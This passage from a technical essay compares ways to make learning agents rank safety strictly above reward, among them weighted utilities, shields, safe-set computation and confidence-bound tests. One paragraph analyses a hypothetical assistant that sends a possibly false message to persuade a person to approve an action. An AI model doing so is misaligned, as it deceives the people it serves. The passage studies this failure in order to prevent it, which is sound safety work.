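where c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. The first condition compares what the assistant gains and loses by waiting. Waiting instead of acting raises deference by 2, and it can lower truthfulness by at most 2, low impact by 1 and task reward by 2B. The third condition is the ratio from the delivery example again, the largest reward gain over the smallest gap. Nayebi assumes that the penalty takes finitely many values, so that c exists.

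Under these conditions, Nayebi states, the best policy always waits, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. A second theorem allows for errors. It defines a margin for each condition:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or causes avoidable impact is then at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

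Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned sum, and ε_ctrl is how far the policy's expected utility falls short of the best. If failing to wait lowers utility by at least Δ₁ and happens with probability P, the policy loses at least P × Δ₁ in expected utility, and a nearly optimal policy can't lose much. Violations therefore grow in proportion to the errors and shrink as the margins widen.

The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible round. This condition is much stronger, because an optimiser tends to find the rare cases in which the learned utility is too high. The published ε_ctrl is measured in the true utility, which no planner can observe. If the planner measures its shortfall in the learned utility instead, the same argument gives ε_ctrl + 2ε_model.

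### What the bound is worth

The bound depends on errors in the weighted sum, which grow with the weights. Suppose the weights are 400, 220, 210, 200 and 1, with B at 1 and c at 0.1. If the planner maximizes the learned utility exactly and each of the five utilities is off by at most 0.001, the sum can be off by about 1.03, and the bound on failure is about 14%. No other choice of weights brings it below about 12%. With c at 0.01, the best bound for any choice of weights is about 97%, which guarantees almost nothing.

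Raising the top weight helps deference at the expense of the other values:

| Bound on the probability of | α₁ = 400 | α₁ = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to wait | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Lying | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Avoidable impact | 11% | 51% |

These are upper limits, and an actual assistant might do far better, but they follow the same pattern as the delivery robot's choices between A and B. Nayebi suggests that future schemes could widen the gaps between weights when the agent is more uncertain, which would give the lower values the least influence when the noise is greatest.

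Even without learning error, a finite weight can let the assistant accept some risk of sending a false message in return for task reward. The truthfulness proof replaces each false message with a true one, but whether a message is true can depend on a state the assistant doesn't observe. Suppose a message has a 0.1% chance of being false and would raise the expected task reward by 1, by persuading the person to approve a useful action. With the weights above, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.001 × 210 = 0.42, which is less than the gain of 1, so the assistant sends the message. Under strict priority it would stay silent. The exact theorem therefore seems to hold only for messages whose truth the assistant can establish.

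The version for many rounds is more fragile still. It requires every margin to exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

where γ is the discount factor. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights alone can't achieve this when γ is 0.5 or more, and recommends clipping rewards. Clipping every round by the same rule doesn't help, because it shrinks the immediate margin along with the later rewards. The real limit is also lower than 0.5. Δ₃ is always below α₄, and the required order makes the sum of the weights more than 4.5 times α₄, so all three margins can be wide enough only if γ is below 0.1. The bound on failure then grows more than tenfold with each additional round. Designers usually choose a γ close to 1.

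Nayebi's construction is therefore a quantified approximation to strict priority. It improves on an ordinary reward with a safety penalty because the designer can see the exchange rates and state the assumptions behind them. Some of its utilities also avoid near-ties by design. For example, deference is either +1 or −1, so the assistant can't wait slightly less in exchange for a large reward.

### Limiting the reward instead

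The required weight is a ratio, and a designer can reduce it by limiting the reward that safety has to outweigh. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* considers an agent that knows which actions are permitted and has its own value for each action. In its example, the agent gets a reward of 3 for bringing someone water in time, or a different reward for doing its own task and letting the person go thirsty. A penalty of 10 for the harm stops working once the reward for the agent's own task exceeds 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003.

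Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small factor fails in the same way. With a factor of 0.01, a single reward of about 3,400 for the harmful action is enough to overcome the reduction.

If the agent's values always stay between −M and M, a fixed penalty on forbidden actions guarantees that it chooses a permitted one if and only if the penalty exceeds 2M. At 2M, a forbidden action can tie with a permitted one. If the values have no upper limit, no fixed penalty can guarantee a permitted choice.

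The alternative is to compress the values. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises with t and stays between 0 and 1. The agent scores a permitted action of value t as 1 + σ(t) and a forbidden one as σ(t). Every permitted action then scores above 1 and every forbidden one below 1, however large the values become. The order among permitted actions stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices as it would under a hard veto on forbidden ones.

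Compression works here because "permitted" is a yes-or-no property that something else has already determined. Collision probabilities come in degrees, and compressing the reward fixes only the numerator of the ratio. Suppose the robot divides its rewards by 20, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and subtracts one unit for each 0.002 of collision probability. It then selects B when it has the true values, but only because the designer knew that the gap was 0.002. This score is the weighted sum with a weight of 10,000, divided by 20, so the robot still selects A over B 39% of the time when it has only estimates.

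The function σ does worse. It turns rewards of 5 and 9 into 0.9933 and 0.9999, so with the same noise A beats B 49.6% of the time. In 32-bit arithmetic, permitted actions worth 20 and 30 both score exactly 2, so the agent can't distinguish between them.

### Penalties calculated from the environment

When a catastrophe ends the run, the weight on safety is a penalty for reaching an unsafe final state. A designer who knows enough about the environment can calculate how large that penalty must be.

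Suppose a run lasts at most 100 steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, so total rewards differ by at most 100. If nothing in the environment is random, a policy either causes a catastrophe or doesn't. The smallest nonzero gap in catastrophe probability is then 1, and any penalty above 100 is enough. If chance plays a part, two policies might differ in catastrophe probability by only 0.001, and the designer needs a penalty above 100,000 to be sure the safer one scores higher. The required penalty therefore grows as runs get longer and as the agent has less control over whether a catastrophe happens.

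The four-step problem of Shakerinava and colleagues is simple enough to calculate by hand, because movement is certain except for a 0.1 chance of disaster on leaving some states. A policy that leaves such states k times stays safe with probability 0.9^k, where k is at most 4. The closest two of these probabilities, 0.729 and 0.6561, differ by 0.0729, so a penalty for disaster of about 14 times the range of total rewards reproduces strict priority exactly.

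Suppose a designer knew only that every probability was a multiple of 0.1. After four steps, catastrophe probabilities would be multiples of 0.0001, so the safe penalty would be 10,000 times the range. After ten steps, it would be ten billion times the range. A penalty that is certain to be large enough can easily be too large to learn with, because it multiplies the noise in every estimate of risk.

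### Strict priority as a limit

For any two given options, a large enough weight on safety ranks them the same way strict priority does. In this sense, strict priority is the limit of ordinary utilities as that weight goes to infinity, and one could treat the vector utilities in Hausner's theorem as shorthand for a single utility with a very large weight.

The limit loses Continuity. In the earlier example, the robot chooses between a certain delivery worth 9 and a gamble between a delivery worth 20 and a collision. It is indifferent when the chance of a collision is about 0.11% if the weight is 10,000, or about 0.0011% if the weight is a million. The point of indifference moves towards zero as the weight grows, and at the limit it no longer exists.

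The limit can be written as a single score by enlarging the number system. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) describes a method that gives the lower objectives "infinitesimal" weights, which are smaller than every positive real number. The method is exact and avoids the search for a large enough weight. But it ranks options just as strict priority does, so it has the same problem when estimated values never tie.

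With noisy estimates, the order of the limits also matters. If the robot stops at 10,000 trips per route and the weight goes to infinity, it ends up choosing A and B equally often. If the weight stays at 10,000 and the number of trips goes to infinity, it always chooses B. Letting both grow works if the weight grows more slowly than the square root of the number of trips, because the noise in the scores still shrinks.

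For example, the weight could be 100 times the fourth root of the number of trips on each route. This weight passes 5,500 after about 9.2 million trips, when the noise in comparing A with B is about 0.26 units and the true difference is 4. By 20 million trips the robot takes B almost every time. This schedule, like a slowly shrinking tolerance, is eventually right for every fixed set of routes.

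## Can safety be put first without comparing estimated values?

Tolerances, thresholds and finite weights all act on estimated safety values, so errors in those estimates affect all three. A designer can avoid comparing estimates by giving the agent a yes-or-no test of safety. The agent discards every action that fails and chooses among the rest by reward. This reproduces strict priority exactly if the test depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. But the designer then needs a complete list of possible events, and the agent needs at least one risk-free action.

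### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers that use such a test. The test may reject a safe action, but it must never pass an unsafe one. An action passes only if every state it can lead to is safe and offers at least one action that also passes. An agent that starts in such a state therefore always has a permitted action.

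The methods differ in how they prevent unsafe actions. Suppose the delivery robot would otherwise steer 20 degrees left, but only angles up to 12 degrees pass the safety check.

- With masking, the robot can choose only among the permitted angles in the first place.
- With replacement, it proposes 20 degrees and the program substitutes a permitted action, either a random one or a fixed emergency action such as braking.
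- With projection, the program substitutes the closest permitted action, which is 12 degrees.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three kept the agents safe throughout, while agents without a test still broke the safety rules after training had converged. On the drone, replacement earned the most reward on average. When the agent also received a small penalty each time the program stepped in, replacement and projection earned more than the average agent without a test.

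Projection caused the most trouble in practice. It puts the action on the edge of the permitted set, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe or leave the program unable to find a permitted action. Krasowski and colleagues suggest aiming slightly inside the edge. Like a tolerance, this margin absorbs small errors, but it gives up some reward rather than some safety.

### Shields computed from a model

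In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the safety test in advance from a simplified model of the environment and call the result a shield. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whichever of those moves the environment makes.

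One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. It allows closing the valve only at 4 litres or more, because the tank might lose 3 litres before the valve can open again. Within these limits, the agent learns when to open the valve to use the least energy.

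The model contains ranges but no probabilities, so the shield requires no estimates. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking it would create some chance of breaking the safety rule, whatever the agent did next. In their driving simulation, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed and learned faster.

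### When catastrophe is avoidable with probability one

Shields work without probabilities because, in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, whether an agent can avoid catastrophe with probability one depends only on which transitions have a probability above zero. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) records this as a known result and adds that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the states from which the agent can avoid catastrophe with probability one.

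Suppose the delivery robot moves between five states. A crash ends the run, and the other four offer these actions:

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Wait | Depot |
| Depot | Main road | Market |
| Depot | Back road | Market or Alley |
| Market | Return | Depot |
| Alley | Reverse | Market or Slope |
| Alley | Continue | Depot or Slope |
| Slope | Brake | Depot or Crash |

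The program starts with every state except Crash and repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set:

1. The set is Depot, Market, Alley and Slope.
2. On Slope, the only action can end in Crash, so the program removes Slope.
3. In Alley, both actions can lead to Slope, so the program removes Alley.
4. Depot and Market each have an action that is certain to stay inside the set, so the program stops.

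The safe set contains Depot and Market. At Depot, the robot may wait or take the main road, but it may not take the back road, which can lead to Alley. If the main road earns 9, the back road 20 and waiting nothing, the robot takes the main road.

The computation used no probabilities. Suppose every action with two possible outcomes has a 0.1 chance of the worse one. The probability that a trip on the back road ends in a crash is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If each chance is 0.9, the crash probability is 73%, and if each is 0.001, it is one in a billion. The safe set is the same in all three cases. It changes only if a probability becomes exactly zero or an impossible transition becomes possible. For example, if the brakes could never fail, Slope would join the safe set, then Alley, and the robot could take the back road.

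This gives exact strict priority. A policy that starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions has zero probability of crashing over the whole run, because each permitted step adds no risk. Any other policy has some chance of leaving the set, and once outside, no policy can rule out a crash. The permitted policies are therefore exactly those that tie for safest, and they are ranked by reward. The program proves the tie from the structure of the problem.

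One kind of near-tie also disappears in a finite model, because an agent that can bring the risk as close to zero as it likes can also bring it to exactly zero. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states this for objectives of the form "never enter these states".

However, strict priority is still hypersensitive to tiny risks. When the back road's risk is one in a billion, the robot still gives up 11 units of reward on every trip to avoid it. If the main road had a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to Alley, the robot would never leave the depot.

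### Transitions missing from the model

The guarantee holds only if the model includes every transition that can happen. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and Alshiekh and colleagues make the same assumption. The model may also include transitions that never happen, which only makes the test stricter. But if it omits a transition that can happen, the test can pass an unsafe action.

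A shield can also stop working when the model is wrong. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the agent wins automatically as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. They chose this rule because the shield is only required to work in environments that fit the model. But once the agent has won, no later action can make it lose, so the shield permits every action from then on. The designer would need a separate rule for that case, such as stopping the robot.

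If the designer builds the list of transitions from recorded trips, rare ones may be missing. The chance of never observing a transition with probability p in N attempts is

(1 − p)^N

If the robot's brakes fail on average once in 10,000 uses, they will get through 10,000 uses without failing about 37% of the time. The program would then classify Slope as safe and permit the back road.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this problem has no general solution. They compare two environments that are identical except that the effects of two actions in one state are swapped. One action eventually leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. Each attempt moves the agent out of the starting state with probability p. Until the agent has seen a transition out of that state, it can only guess which environment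 it is in. If it guesses wrong and keeps repeating the action, it will reach the bad state with certainty, however small p is. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, the agent needs at least 2,302 attempts when p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues describe two relevant ways to avoid this result. The first is to require safety only for a fixed number of steps. A transition with a probability of one in a million adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk of a 100-step run, so overlooking it does limited harm. But the agent then learns a policy that is nearly as safe as possible rather than one with zero risk. The second is to declare a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.001, the chance that 10,000 attempts at an action all miss a particular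 possible outcome is less than one in 20,000. The designer has to know this minimum from some other source, as with the gap between two routes.

Designers also leave out transitions deliberately. Almost any road carries some chance of a falling tree or a sudden mechanical failure, and a model that included every such event would have an empty safe set. A designer who ignores every event rarer than one in a billion is applying a tolerance to the model rather than to the agent's values. Krasowski and colleagues mention another common adjustment, legal safety, under which the agent isn't blamed for unavoidable collisions that others cause.

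### Ranked logical objectives

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that must learn without a list of transitions. Each objective is a logical statement about a whole run, such as "never enter a dangerous square" or "keep returning to squares 1 and 2". The agent ranks policies lexicographically by the probability that each statement is true.

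In one test, a robot on a 4-by-7 grid moved one or two squares at a time with equal probability. When its first objective was to keep returning to either of two pairs of numbered squares, it learned to do so with probability 1 and avoided danger with probability 0.75. When its first objective was to avoid danger, it did so with probability 1 and kept returning to the numbered squares with probability 0.5. Both results matched the exact solutions.

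Although the objectives are logical, the learning method relies on finite weights. Because noise would decide a strict comparison, Hahn and colleagues combine all the objectives into a single reward. The lowest objective has a weight of 1, and each higher one has a weight at least

1 + 1/p_min

times that of the objective below it. Here p_min is the smallest nonzero difference between the probabilities with which any two policies achieve an objective. (They consider only policies that don't randomise and depend only on the current state, so there are finitely many.) For a p_min of 0.002, the ratio has to be at least 501. Their default ratio is 10, which meets the condition only if p_min is at least about 0.11.

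The method has a second finite parameter, ζ, because the agent can't wait forever to find out whether it will keep returning to a square. Each time the agent makes progress and claims credit for it, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ and the agent receives the reward. To guarantee the correct ranking, 1 − ζ has to be small compared with p_min divided by the sum of the weights. With two objectives and a p_min of 0.002, that quotient is about 0.000004, so the agent would have to make progress about 250,000 times in an average run before it received any reward. With the default ζ of 0.99, the average is 100. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that in an earlier version with a single objective, too, how close ζ must be to 1 depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know.

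Hahn and colleagues found that the method worked reliably in their tests anyway, after they tuned its parameters by hand. When they checked a learned policy, they treated action values within 1% of each other as equal by default.

### Learned tests

If no one can write down a model, the agent may have to learn the test. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* does this in a small simulated world, where an agent may have to bring people water. A neural network gives every action an acceptability score between 0 and 1, and the agent may take only actions that score at least 1/2. The score takes account of later consequences. For example, when the water is poisoned and two steps remain before the deadline, doing another task causes no immediate harm but leaves too little time to help, so only replacing the water passes. The agent caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

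That world has only 27 kinds of situation, so the designer can check the score for each. A robot that recognises hazards by camera will meet situations that nobody has checked, and its test will sometimes be wrong. No reward can overrule a rejection, but pursuing reward makes the errors worse because it leads the robot towards dangerous actions that the test has passed by mistake. Suppose the test wrongly passes 1% of dangerous actions, with independent errors, and each junction offers ten dangerous actions that all have higher rewards than the safe ones. At about 9.6% of junctions, the test will pass at least one dangerous action, and the robot will take a dangerous action because of its higher reward.

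A higher cut-off lets fewer dangerous actions through but also rejects more safe ones. Like a tolerance, any cut-off can treat nearly identical scores differently. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, an action that scores 0.501 passes and one that scores 0.499 fails.

### When every action carries some risk

Routes A, B and C all fail a test that requires zero risk, because each has a collision probability of at least 0.010. If the robot can stay in the depot, it stays there permanently. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious test can likewise leave a car parked at the side of the road forever.

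If the robot has no safe action, the test doesn't help it choose. Suppose it is already in Alley, where reversing leads to Slope with probability 0.1 and continuing does so with probability 0.2. The graph doesn't distinguish these actions, because both can lead to Slope. The robot can see that reversing is safer only by comparing probabilities, and if it has only estimates, it faces the original problem again. The rule in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* has the same weakness. When no action scores 1/2 or more, the agent may take only the actions with the highest score, which usually leaves just one because learned scores almost never tie.

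### Admitting routes by a confidence bound

A designer who can't require zero risk can set a limit above zero and demand good evidence that an action's risk is below it. Suppose the limit is 0.011 and the robot has driven each route 10,000 times. It calculates a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on each route's collision probability and admits the route only if the bound is below 0.011. A route passes if a true collision probability of 0.011 would produce as few collisions as the robot observed at most 5% of the time, which here means 92 collisions or fewer.

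The robot then takes the admitted route with the highest reward, or stays in the depot if no route passes. The exact binomial distribution gives these probabilities:

| Trips per route | A passes (same for B) | C passes | No route passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7% | 2% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 0.4% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 93% | almost never | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | almost always | almost never | almost never |

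With little data, the confidence bound mostly keeps the robot in the depot, which reduces its reward but not its safety. A shrinking tolerance would instead send it down C.

Exact ties also stop being a problem, because the robot only has to determine whether each route's probability is below the 0.011 limit, not whether A and B are equally safe. With enough data, both pass and the robot takes B for its higher reward. Only a route with a true probability of almost exactly 0.011 stays unresolved. If that probability is at or above the limit, the robot admits the route at most 5% of the time.

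The 5% limits the chance that a given dangerous route passes a single test, not the chance that an admitted route is dangerous. If the company tests 1,000 routes at the limit and 10 safe ones, about 50 dangerous routes may pass, along with at most 10 safe ones. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, the robot has to divide the 5% among the routes, which makes every test stricter. It also has to divide the 5% among repeated tests of the same route as data come in. If it checked after every trip at the full 5%, a route exactly at the limit would eventually pass by luck. One remedy is to allow an error of 2.5% at the first check, 1.25% at the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

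Someone would have to drive B about 112,000 times to give it a 95% chance of passing, which would cause about 1,100 collisions. A route can pass after only 271 trips if none of them has a collision, but B has only about a 7% chance of doing so. The robot may not drive a route before the route has passed, so the data have to come from human drivers, a simulator or a separate test programme. For a limit of one in a million, a route would need about three million trips without a collision.

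### A fixed level of safety

This test does not use reward, so no amount of reward can get a route past it. In this respect, the test is stricter than any finite weight on safety.

Among the admitted routes, though, the robot ignores further differences in safety. Suppose the company opens a new route with a collision probability of 0.001 and a reward of 8.9. The route passes the test easily, but the robot still takes B, which is ten times as dangerous, because its reward is 0.1 higher. Under strict priority, the robot would take the new route. The test therefore works like the limit in a constrained problem, with a safeguard against insufficient data.

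The test and strict priority agree when only the safest routes can meet the limit. For a limit of zero, the designer knows this condition holds without measuring anything, because no route can have a risk below zero. For any higher limit, the designer would have to know the lowest risk the robot can achieve.
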